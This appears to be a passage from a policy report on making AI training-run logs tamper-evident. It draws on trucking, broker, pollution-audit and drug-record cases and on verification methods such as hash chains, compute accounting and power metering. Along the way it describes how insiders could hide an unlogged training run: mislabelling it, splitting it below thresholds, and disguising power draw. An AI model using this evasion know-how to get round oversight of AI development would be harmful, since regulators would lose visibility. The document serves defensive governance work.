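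Since 18 December 2017, most truck drivers have had to use an electronic logging device, which records driving time automatically by synchronising with the engine, according to the California Highway Patrol. If the truck moves while nobody is logged in, the device saves the trip as unidentified driving, and the trucking company must later assign it to a driver or explain it. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, requires the devices under its 2015 rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*. The rule also makes trucking companies keep papers such as dispatch records and fuel receipts, which inspectors can compare with the log.

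In a study of 11 carriers before the mandate, trucks with devices had 53% fewer driving-hours violations and an 11.7% lower crash rate than trucks without them, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine. The agency warned that the sample over-represented larger fleets. The government predicted that a mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested the mandate's effects. Many large carriers had installed devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The study compared eight of these carriers, as a control group, with smaller carriers, most of which had waited to install them. The data covered four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash between January 2017 and September 2018.

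Truck drivers broke the hours rules much less often after the federal government mandated monitoring devices. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports that violations at carriers with a single truck fell by 43%. EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019) reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36% soon after the mandate and by more than 50% once the agency enforced it strictly, so the devices alone seem to have achieved only part of the improvement.

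Crashes did not fall, and single-truck carriers had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that accidents rose 11.6% for the smallest carriers and 9% for those with 2 to 20 trucks. The published paper concludes more cautiously that crashes at small firms did not fall relative to large ones and may have risen. Scott and colleagues explain this by offence displacement, the idea from criminology that when monitoring makes one offence harder, some people switch to an unmonitored one. On their account, drivers who could no longer extend their working day drove faster to cover the same distance.

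These figures count only violations that inspectors noticed. A driver with a well-falsified log would appear to comply, so the 43% may overstate the improvement. But the speeding suggests that much of the improvement was real, because a driver who could edit the log would have had less reason to hurry.

Some drivers could edit their logs. FreightWaves' *ELD loopholes fueling fraud, driving good carriers out of business, experts warn* quotes a man in the industry who once asked a manufacturer for a "jail-broke version" of its device. It cost $500 a truck and let drivers change their logs completely. Manufacturers certify their own devices, and the agency removes those it later finds don't meet the rules. CDLLife's *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs* (2026) reports that the agency revoked 79 between January 2025 and May 2026. Lockridge (2026) reports in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus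 ELDs From its Certified Device Lisst* that it removed another 133 in November 2026, the most it had ever removed at once. A photograph in Garner-Bunch's *Cracking down on fraud* (2026) shows the agency's head in a parked truck, watching a driver demonstrate a reset that a device's provider can perform.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Securing Our Roads* (2026) acknowledges that "bad actors" used fraudulent electronic logging devices to break the hours rules, though a revoked device may only be unreliable. It also describes stricter vetting of devices since December 2025. FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026) reports that the trucking industry's main association wants to go further and have devices certified. Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026) reports that since April 2026, inspectors who find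 a false log that results from tampering have also taken the driver off the road.

Even when no one has tampered with the device, part of the record depends on the driver. The device detects when the truck is moving, but the driver enters whether a stop was rest or work, such as loading. False duty records were the second most common driver violation in 2025, with 58,382 cases, according to Wiseman (2026) in *CVSA's 2026 International Roadcheck Targets ELD Tampering During May 12-14*.

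The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspection officials, has since studied how carriers cited for log tampering differ from other carriers. The cited carriers had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations* (2026). Inspectors also ordered 7.31% of their drivers off the road, compared with 3.42% at other carriers. This suggests that an inspector who finds one falsified record should look harder at the rest of the company, but it doesn't prove that tampering causes crashes, since a carrier that falsifies its logs may also neglect its brakes.

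For training logs, the most useful feature of the device is its connection to the engine, which lets it record trips that nobody meant to report. A job scheduler records only the jobs that people submit to it, so someone can avoid it by starting a run directly on the machines. A law that required developers to log every change to a model's weights might also push insiders toward methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as adjusting the model's internal signals while it runs.

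### Brokers' messages

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and themselves, to keep copies of communications about their business for three years. In 1997 the SEC let them store records electronically, but only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The industry calls this format "write once, read many", or WORM. The SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* compares it to burning a CD.

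WORM storage makes altering a record very difficult, but it doesn't suit software that updates its files all day. Firms had long seen little benefit in WORM copies, according to Davis Polk (2022), a law firm. In 2022 the SEC added an alternative that lets a firm use ordinary editable storage if its system keeps an audit trail that can be used to re-create a record after someone alters, overwrites or erases it. The system must also be able to re-create interim versions, according to Goodwin's *SEC Revamps Broker-Dealer Recordkeeping Requirements* (2022). The trail must show who made each change and when.

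The same reform loosened another safeguard. Firms that stored records electronically previously had to hire a third party who could download the records and who promised regulators access to them. Forvis Mazars' *SEC Updates Broker Dealer Record Keeping Rules* explains that one of the firm's own executives can now fill this role. This is cheaper and means fewer people can open sensitive files, but it also removes an outsider who could have helped regulators if the executives were under suspicion.

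The largest failure under Rule 17a-4 in recent years was that firms did not keep some business messages at all. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage business agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. It admitted that employees, including managing directors, had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from 2018 to 2020, and that the firm had kept none of these messages. Another 16 firms agreed to pay the SEC a total of $1.1 billion for similar failures in September 2022, and a further 26 agreed to pay about $393 million in August 2024. The futures markets regulator imposed separate fines, including $75 million on JPMorgan.

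As far as these cases show, the archives stayed intact, but they held only conversations on the firms' own systems. Many of the missing messages were probably harmless, since clients like texting and a banker may answer on a personal phone just because it is convenient. Even so, an archive can lose much of its value when people routinely use outside apps, and anyone who wants to hide something can then use the same apps.

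Rule 17a-4 defines a record by its subject, not by the system that carries it, so a firm breaks the rule whenever it fails to keep a business message, even one sent from a private phone. The SEC therefore didn't have to prove that any missing message concealed wrongdoing. AI laws mostly lack an equivalent rule for training runs. The SEC could also look for missing messages outside the firms' archives. In the 2022 cases, the firms collected messages from the personal devices of a sample of bankers and traders, which showed that employees routinely discussed business on them. The other party to a conversation may also have a copy.

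The fines show how widespread the practice was, but not how much of it they stopped. New cases could fall because bankers went back to email, or because they switched to apps that delete messages automatically. Similarly, an AI developer could keep a complete archive of its scheduler's history while doing the hidden run from the earlier example on a few machines that don't report to the scheduler.

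### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories must have an annual audit. A private auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends the readings to the state regulator. Normally the factory chooses and pays the auditor. The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate over an inaccurate report.

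Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would typically cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement.

The researchers and the regulator tested a different system in a two-year randomized trial. It covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of two large cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of these plants, they changed the rules:

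- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned more.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

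Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit. False readings were especially common for soot and dust in the air. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, but repeat measurements put 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Auditors had apparently chosen passing numbers that would not attract attention, and someone inventing an entry in a training run log would probably do the same.

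The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of soot and dust readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

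The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. Those plants risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. This result is less certain than the one on false reports. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

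Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They have weaker evidence about the accuracy bonus. When it began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers also point out that the changes support each other. For example, repeat measurements do little good if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to find work.

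The new system did not make more plants submit audits. In the first year, 70% of plants under the new system filed one, compared with 74% under the old system, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some of the plants that did not file claimed that the rule did not apply to them. The reform reduced false reporting but not the number of missing reports, and a developer that hides a training run is in effect failing to file a report.

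The mathematics of spot checks shows why this matters. If an inspector repeats each reading with a probability of 20%, and the choices are independent, an auditor who falsifies n readings escapes every check with probability:

0.8^n

If an inspector checks a random 20% of readings, the chance of missing all of ten false ones is about 11%, so habitual cheating is risky. The chance of missing a single false reading is 80%. An entry missing from a run log will always escape this kind of check, because the inspector can't sample it.

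The result is most relevant to Illinois, where large AI developers will need an annual audit from 2028. The state's rules on auditors' independence are stricter in some respects than Gujarat's old ones, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who will usually want to be hired again. The comparison is limited, because frontier developers can easily afford a proper audit and a large accounting firm has more reputation to lose than a small pollution laboratory. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries.

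### Drug makers' test records

The logs required in drug manufacturing come closest to what a law on AI training might require. Under 21 CFR Part 11, a 1997 regulation of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), companies must keep secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails for their electronic records. The trail must show when someone created, changed or deleted a record, and a change may not hide the earlier entry. Companies must keep the trail for as long as the record and let the FDA copy it.

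The FDA announced in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing several parts of the regulation, including the part on audit trails, while other manufacturing rules continued to apply. That may explain why its warning letters on computer problems often cite a more general rule. *Current FDA's Warning Letters on IT Topics* notes that such letters to makers of finished medicines always cite a duty to ensure that only authorised staff change production and control records.

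Inspectors have found audit trails missing or switched off at several companies. At USV Limited, someone had disabled the audit trail on two laboratory instruments, and laboratory staff could delete analysis results. *German Company receives FDA Warning Letter for Data Integrity Issues* describes a 2016 letter to BBT Biotech, where staff permanently deleted raw data from a system without an audit trail, and nobody could show that they had copied all of it first. More recently, in April 2026, the French manufacturer Fareva Amboise received a letter partly about inadequate controls over deleting and changing data, according to *FDA Warning Letter Due to Inadequate Controls over Data Deletion*.

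An audit trail is also of little use if everyone has an administrator's powers or nobody reads it. *Data Integrity Problems as Main Topic of an FDA Warning Letter* describes a case in which all the laboratory staff shared one account that could change and delete files, so even a perfect trail could not have identified who deleted a file. Inspectors found relevant files in the computer's recycle bin. Managers had also released a batch without reviewing the audit trail of the software that tested it, although the FDA had criticised the same failure in 2017.

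Other falsification happened before anything was recorded on a computer. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal* describes a microbiologist who documented routine samples and, when inspectors asked, admitted never taking them. *FDA Warning Letter on missing Audit Trails and Raw Data Review* describes another company, where operators recorded and printed only the filter tests that passed. The inspector discovered this by watching them work on several days. No audit trail would have revealed it, because each entry was accurate and the failed tests had no entries.

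The FDA has also objected to a trick similar to labelling the hidden run an "evaluation test". Before an official test, a laboratory may legitimately run a sample through an instrument to check that the instrument works. In these trial runs, some laboratories used samples from the actual batch, saw whether it would pass, and kept the results out of the official file. The FDA's guidance on data integrity prohibits this practice under the name "testing into compliance". To detect it, an inspector has to look at the data from every run, including runs the laboratory labelled unimportant.

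Even a working audit trail can be deleted. In November 2024 the FDA warned the sponsor of a clinical trial after someone deleted data on important outcomes along with their audit trails, according to Clinical Pathways' *FDA Warning Letter to Sponsor* (2025). Manufacturing has the same weakness. If a company stores the trail and the records in the same system, anyone with enough access can delete both.

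*FDA issues Warning Letter due to severe Violations of Data Integrity* describes a company whose staff had deleted files. The company said that the files were working copies and that the originals were still in the database. The FDA called this answer inadequate because the company had not reviewed its past data to assess the effect. In effect, the company had to show that the deletion was harmless. This gives a regulator a considerable advantage, because it might otherwise have to prove what was in a file that no longer exists.

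These letters can't show whether Part 11 reduced falsification overall, because the FDA writes them to companies that failed an inspection. Many other manufacturers may keep honest records partly because of the rule. The letters do show that a legal duty to have an audit trail doesn't guarantee that it stays switched on. In the cases above, inspectors found the failures because they went to the site, where they could check an instrument's settings, look through a recycle bin and question staff. The EU's AI Office probably has no power to inspect a developer's site in this way when it investigates a model.

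### Who records, who pays and who can measure again

The table compares the four cases with run logs as they are today.

| Case | Who creates the record | Is capture automatic? | Who pays the checker? | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers' hours | The device, with some entries by the driver | Yes for driving, no for other work | Government | Odometer, fuel receipts, dispatch records |
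| Brokers' messages | The firm's archive | Only on the firm's own systems | Government and an industry-funded regulator | The other party's copy |
| Gujarat audits, old system | The auditor | No | The factory | None as a routine |
| Gujarat audits, new system | The auditor | No | A central fund | Repeat measurements of 20% of readings |
| Drug tests | Laboratory instruments and staff | Partly | Government, partly from industry fees | New tests on stored samples |
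| Run logs | The developer's systems | Yes, for jobs that go through the scheduler | The developer, in Illinois from 2028 | Cloud bills, if the developer rents its machines; saved checkpoints |

Automatic capture seems to help most with careless or routine falsification. Truck drivers can no longer easily write down a false number, as they used to. But the brokers' archives also captured messages automatically, and employees avoided them by using another phone, which took no technical skill. The truck's device is attached to the thing it measures, whereas the archives covered only one of several ways to send a message. A scheduler is more like the archives because it is only one of several ways to start a job.

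Auditors in Gujarat still recorded the readings themselves and could have invented them, but they became more honest when the factory no longer paid them and someone might independently measure the same chimney ten days later. Drug regulators can also have a batch retested, because manufacturers must keep reserve samples until a year after it expires, generally enough to repeat the required tests twice. The closest equivalent in AI training is a saved checkpoint, which an investigator can test years later or use to rerun the next stretch of training. Checkpoints are easier to remove than a chimney, though, and insiders can delete those of a model that nobody else knows about.

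Write-once (WORM) storage is the strongest protection in the four cases against changes to existing records, but it did nothing about records that firms never captured. Laws that focus on retention therefore probably work best at stopping firms from rewriting old files.

Four cases are too few to separate these influences properly. The industries also differ in wealth, penalties and the number of companies, and only Gujarat had a randomized trial. Still, in the two cases with measured improvements, trucks and Gujarat, officials could compare the paperwork with something physical.

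### Trucks are easier to count than training runs

Regulators in these industries usually know which trucks or factories they should have records for, because trucks have number plates and pass inspection stations, and factories have addresses and chimneys. Even in Gujarat, where the regulator had no definitive list of plants that needed audits, the researchers could assemble one from the regulator's file of 2,771 potentially polluting plants. Officials then had to determine whether each plant's reading was true.

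Insiders can start a training run without building anything or bringing in new machines, because it is a program that runs on processors already operating in a building that already uses large amounts of electricity. An inspector could count the processors accurately and still not know how many models they had trained.

Processor time can be counted, and a regulator could try to compare the total available with the total in the run logs. Imagine a developer with 10,000 GPUs. Over 90 days they provide:

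10,000 × 90 = 900,000 GPU-days

The hidden run in the earlier calculation took about 70 GPU-days, or 0.008% of the developer's processor time. If the developer could account for 99% of that time, the unexplained 1% would be 9,000 GPU-days, enough for more than 120 such runs. Some unexplained time is normal, because machines break down and jobs crash. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Someone hiding a run that took an hour or two on a thousand GPUs could attribute the time to a fault.

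The same comparison works far better for large runs. A secret pretraining run of a million GPU-days would use more than this whole cluster could provide in a quarter, so the developer could not attribute the missing GPU time to breakdowns. Experience with trucks and factories is therefore more useful for judging whether a law could reveal an undeclared frontier model than for judging whether it could reveal a short modification of a declared one.

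In some ways AI developers should be easier to supervise than trucking companies. The United States has hundreds of thousands of trucking companies, many with one truck and very thin profits, while only a few dozen companies train the most capable models. A regulator could therefore examine each developer much more closely than a roadside inspector examines a driver. Computers can also record their own activity in far more detail than a truck can, and an investigator can sometimes repeat part of a training run, which isn't possible with a truck's past trips.

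A reduction in falsification that counts as success in other industries may not be enough for AI. A 43% fall in hours violations or an 80% fall in false pollution reports is a large public benefit, because the harm from fatigue and pollution is proportional to how common they are. But the danger from hidden models is concentrated in a few cases. A law that persuaded nearly every engineer to log every run honestly would greatly improve the industry's records, but could still miss the one group of executives with a strong reason to turn off logging.

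## What would a law need to contain to make run logs hard to falsify or switch off?

A law would have to make developers log every training run that matters, place evidence of the log outside the company, and let an independent person compare the log with the computing power the developer used. Cryptography can easily expose altered and deleted entries. It helps much less with unlogged runs, disabled logging, and documents that misdescribe the log, so a law must address these with duties and outside checks.

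### A log that shows when someone has changed it

A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string, called a secure hash, that changes if anyone alters the file. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string. A logging program can use the function to link a log's entries.

Call the function H and the entry in position t of the log r_t. The program calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

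h_t = H(h_(t−1), r_t)

Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point. Suppose a developer's log has 1,000 entries, and on Friday the developer lodges the latest hash, h_1000, with a regulator. Over the weekend, an insider changes the username in entry 400. The edited entry gives a different h_400, which in turn changes every later hash up to h_1000. If the insider leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recalculates the chain finds a mismatch at entry 400. The insider can instead recalculate all 601 hashes from entry 400 onwards, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The log is then internally consistent, but its last hash no longer matches the one the regulator received on Friday.

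Most of the protection therefore comes from depositing hashes outside the company. A chain that the company keeps entirely to itself protects against little more than careless editing. Frequent deposits also help to locate a change. If the regulator has a hash for every hundredth entry, and h_300 matches but h_400 doesn't, somebody changed, added or removed something between entries 301 and 400.

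Entries written since the last deposit have no such protection. The hidden run in the earlier example would take about an hour and forty minutes on a thousand GPUs. With hourly deposits, the entry recording its start would be protected before the run finished, whereas quarterly deposits would give the insiders weeks to alter the entry.

The chain cannot detect an entry that was false from the start or a run that was never logged. If the insiders label the job "evaluation test" when they start it, the chain preserves the false label. If they never enter the run, the 1,000 entries describe other jobs, and every hash still matches. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a similar limit in its own tamper-evident log for AI agents. An outsider need not trust where the records are stored, but must still trust the software that captures them and the key that signs them.

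*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that forward-secure audit logs, in which someone who steals today's key still can't forge yesterday's entries, predate current AI systems. The law has not required such logs. According to *NovaFabric*, the EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems and the American rules for drug makers' records specify what evidence must exist, but not a tamper-evident format for it.

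### What each entry should contain

A useful log entry would identify the run precisely enough for someone else to check it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed records that cover the datasets and their versions, the code, the software environment, the hyperparameters, the type of processor, the start and end times, and hashes of the output. A law aimed at insiders would also have to require each entry to name who started the job and who approved it.

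The most valuable fields are probably the hashes of the starting weights and the resulting weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) publishes both for each run. If every entry has them, the log links each model to the one it was trained from. An inspector who found an unfamiliar weights file in storage could hash it and check whether the log lists it as the output of a run. If it didn't, the developer would need to explain the file.

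Some weights files would match no log entry for innocent reasons. Engineers routinely convert weights to a more compact number format, which changes the hash without any training, so the log would have to cover conversions too. The method also wouldn't catch insiders who kept their variant on a machine the inspector never saw.

Run logs are harder to falsify when the training platform writes them instead of the engineer's code. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), the platform records the inputs, settings, environment and outputs of every job. This would stop an engineer from leaving out the starting weights or inventing a dataset. It protects less well against an executive who can tell the platform's administrators to change the platform, unless someone outside the company runs it or checks its software.

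### Checking that an entry is true

An investigator can test a logged run by repeating part of it, as in Proof-of-Learning. Researchers have recently tried to make the evidence harder to fake and to reduce the computation needed to check it.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that writes a signed entry in a hash chain for each update to the weights. Each entry includes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the update, and the system replays a random sample of about 1% of the updates to check that they produce the recorded result. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and needed at most 11% more memory. The system detected nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap training data in amounts large enough to influence the model.

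Random replay relies on the same arithmetic as the spot checks in Gujarat, but it works well here because a false run usually needs many false updates. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, the probability that none of the false ones is replayed is about 37% for 100 false updates but only 0.7% for 500. The fingerprints would also show any large change made between two recorded updates.

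The system relies on the trainer being unable to tamper with a small, deliberately obscured program that signs the entries. That is a reasonable assumption for researchers competing on a public leaderboard, the use Liu and Sharma have in mind, but it is less safe for a company with excellent engineers and a strong motive to cheat. The certificate also covers only the run that produced it, so a genuine certificate for the public model would not show that someone had later retrained it in secret.

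*SciCheck* instead has scientists post the full specification of each run to a tamper-evident ledger before training starts. Anyone can then check whether the run followed the plan, and the ledger keeps rejected runs as well as successful ones. A similar rule for AI developers would make it harder to relabel a run afterwards. But *SciCheck* leaves exploratory runs off the ledger so that scientists can experiment freely, and the insiders would surely call their run exploratory.

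### Proofs that reveal no secrets

Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove a statement about its training without revealing the weights or the data, but they are very slow for full training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. Training a large language model takes a great many steps, each requiring far more computation.

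Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving how the finished model performs on tests instead. The developer first commits to the weights, in effect by lodging a fingerprint of them. The auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how the committed model scores on them. Because the weights are fixed before the developer sees the questions, it can't tune the model to pass. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. An auditor could use this method to confirm that a declared model refuses dangerous requests, but not that no other version exists.

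Fine-tuning may be easier to prove than pretraining. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls one common kind of fine-tuning the natural starting point because it changes only a small add-on and leaves the base model fixed. In their June 2026 proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that an existing system needs about 250 seconds on one GPU to prove a single step of this kind of fine-tuning for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take about 69 hours to prove, which is slow but feasible for a small number of important runs.

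Their own design is for pretraining at the largest scale. The developer would publish hashes of its data, starting weights and model design before the run and, at every step, add hashes of intermediate calculations to a chain. An auditor would sign the end of the chain before revealing which steps to check. Devices on the cables between machines would record hashes of the traffic, because a developer could otherwise invent consistent records for calculations that never took place.

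Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these proofs would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run, and that a proof of concept is about 36 months away. Nobody has built the system, and they list 13 open problems. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning after pretraining, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each word. No developer could comply today with a law that required such proofs.

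### Finding the runs that nobody entered

An inspector needs evidence from outside the log to find a run that is missing from it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre adds up its declared and verified work and compares the total with the work its chips could have done.

A cluster of 10,000 accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) provides 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month (720 hours). If the log accounts for 98% of that time, the remaining 144,000 accelerator-hours are enough for about 85 runs like the hidden one. The monthly total would expose a single such run only if the log accounted for all but about 0.02% of the cluster's time.

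Comparing hourly records for each machine would work better. The hidden run would appear as an hour and forty minutes of unexplained time on a tenth of the cluster, which looks quite unlike scattered faults. The insiders could respond by using 100 accelerators for 17 hours, or by attaching the work to a declared job. Both take more planning, and the second makes the declared job use more time than it should.

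The two amounts may also differ when the developer is honest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. An inspector who didn't know about the repeated calculations would find a very large discrepancy, and a dishonest developer could cite such repetition to explain away a discrepancy that had another cause.

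Developers that own their machines have no cloud bills to compare with their logs. A power meter outside the machines might serve instead if somebody else installs and guards it, because such a meter is harder for the operator to falsify than the chips' own counters.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work could fit within an energy total that looks consistent with the declared work. The same calculation can use very different amounts of energy depending on the number format and even the values being multiplied, so an operator can run its declared work using less energy and use the rest for something else. Based on measurements from A100 GPUs, the paper reports that in the worst case a meter could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work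 may use a faster number format. A schedule the researchers designed to evade the meter hid at least 0.41 of capacity.

The strictest additional checks, including rerunning the declared work under observed conditions, lowered the limit to 0.059. For the cluster above, that still allows work equivalent to about 425,000 accelerator-hours, far more than the hidden run needs.

Meters are better at detecting whether training is happening at all. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a facility whose operator had declared that it was only answering users. When the operator wasn't trying to hide training, their method detected at least 96% of runs within five minutes,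 with false alarms in 1% of cases. When the operator used the best disguise they found, the method still detected 87% of runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, that disguise nearly doubled the computing that training needed.

These results come from simulated power data, and other equipment with a regular cycle can trigger the detector. The method would also be of little use in a building where the developer openly trains models every day, since the meter would keep detecting known training. A law could make the method more useful by letting developers declare certain clusters as reserved for serving users. A meter there would only need to show whether any training was taking place. Insiders who wanted to hide a run would then have to do it among the declared training jobs, where the log and the hourly accounts are most detailed.

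None of these measures would cover machines the regulator doesn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspecting for undeclared clusters and using suppliers' records, since data centres need many specialised components besides chips. The equivalent for a company would be an inventory of its accelerators that an auditor could check against purchase invoices.

People in the field disagree about how close such methods are to being useful. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify many international agreements on AI without speculative advances in technology. The post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is more sceptical. Its author would want checks that account for more than 95% of computation, or one of two other demanding safeguards, and knows of no prototype that reaches those levels. Both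 mainly concern large-scale AI development. In the cluster above, accounting for 95% of computation would still leave 360,000 accelerator-hours unexplained, so meeting that standard would not rule out a short fine-tuning run.

### Which runs the law should cover

A legal duty to log would make it a violation to leave a run unlogged, which is otherwise permitted. If the duty covered only runs above a set size, the insiders could avoid it by splitting a run into smaller jobs, saving the weights after each job and starting the next one from them. For example, a threshold of 10^21 operations would cover the hidden run, at 2.4 × 10^21, but not the same run split into three jobs of 8 × 10^20 operations each.

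The law could prevent this by adding together all runs that descend from the same weights. A simpler rule would require developers to log every run, however short, that starts from the weights of a model above the legal threshold.

The log entry for a run should exist before the run starts, and one way to enforce this is through the machines themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals under which a training run would execute only after all the required parties had signed it cryptographically. If one of the keys belonged to someone outside the company, insiders could not start an unlogged run on those machines. For thousands of small jobs a day, the outside party would have to sign automatically, without judging each one, but this would still guarantee an entry. The paper also describes a security processor in a tamper-proof case that would produce records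 of training and erase its secrets if someone broke in, but this is a design for future hardware, so a law could not require it next year.

### Gaps, and notice before logging stops

A law that treats gaps in a log as violations must also make those gaps visible. A logging program can write a short entry every minute even when nothing is happening, which gives 43,200 entries in a 30-day month. If somebody switches it off for 100 minutes, about 100 entries will be missing. With hourly deposits, the outside holder would also notice a missing hash without inspecting anything.

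Logging can fail by accident, so a fine for every missing minute would be unreasonable. The law could require the developer to report a gap within a day and show from other records what the affected machines were doing. A developer that did so would face no penalty. The developer would have to explain the gap, much as American drug inspectors require a manufacturer to explain deleted test data.

The expected penalty for an unexplained gap has to exceed what the developer saves by deleting the log. In the earlier example, deletion saved the developer €60 million in expected fines. If the outside holder is certain to notice and prove the gap, the fine for it would have to exceed €60 million. If the chance is only one half, the fine would have to exceed €120 million.

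Planned interruptions need a separate rule, so that engineers can't use maintenance as an excuse for an unrecorded pause. A developer that wants to replace its scheduler could notify the regulator, state how long logging would be off, and record the stop and restart in the chain. A simpler backup system could keep logging during the interruption.

The same rule should apply to officials. The EU's AI Office can have a developer switch off logging of the Office's access during an evaluation, for good reasons of secrecy. The Office could keep its own hash-chained log of what its evaluators did and deposit the hashes with another body. If the weights later leaked, both the developer and the Office would have evidence of who had accessed the system.

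### Copies outside the company

A law can require the developer to deposit either the whole log or only its hashes with the regulator. With the whole log, the regulator can still read the record if the developer's copy is destroyed. Hashes only let the regulator detect changes. If the developer deletes the log, the regulator can prove that it existed but not what was in it, so a law that requires only hashes also needs to require the developer to keep the log.

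*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that devices on a data centre's network record what ran. An outside verifier would receive only signed hashes, and the operator would keep the readable evidence. The verifier could later pick random samples, which the operator would have to place in a secure environment for checking. If the operator disabled the devices, the missing hashes would reveal it. Cankaya has rival governments in mind, so the draft assumes much more hostility than a domestic regulator would normally face. The system is still a plan, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

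A much simpler scheme would be enough for a domestic law. The developer could send one hash of the log every hour to the regulator and to a second body, such as an auditor or a court registry. Someone who wanted to rewrite the log unnoticed would then have to corrupt both bodies.

### People who sign, and people who check

The law could require named officers to certify each quarter that the log covers every run required to be logged, on every machine in the inventory. The heads of computing and security should sign as well as the chief executive, because they would know whether the log is complete. Officers who signed a certificate they knew to be false would be personally liable, whereas present AI laws penalize only the company.

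The officers' certificate helps with runs that nobody logged. It also helps with compiled documents that misdescribe the log, if the officers must also certify that the documents match the log. It is weakest when the officers who sign it are the insiders. Even then, they would probably have to ask subordinates to confirm parts of it, and some might refuse.

An auditor whom the developer did not choose should then test the certificate. The trial in Gujarat supports this, though it tested the change together with fixed fees and repeat measurements. Illinois, by contrast, lets developers choose and pay their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. It also proposes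 an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, similar to the body that oversees financial auditors of listed American companies.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes and how computing power is allocated, and to interview staff. An auditor could then pick a block of processor time and ask which run used it. But of the four levels of audit assurance they define, only the highest would rule out serious deception by the company, and they consider the top two not yet feasible. If they are right, an auditor today could find a careless omission but could not guarantee finding one that the company's leaders had carefully concealed.

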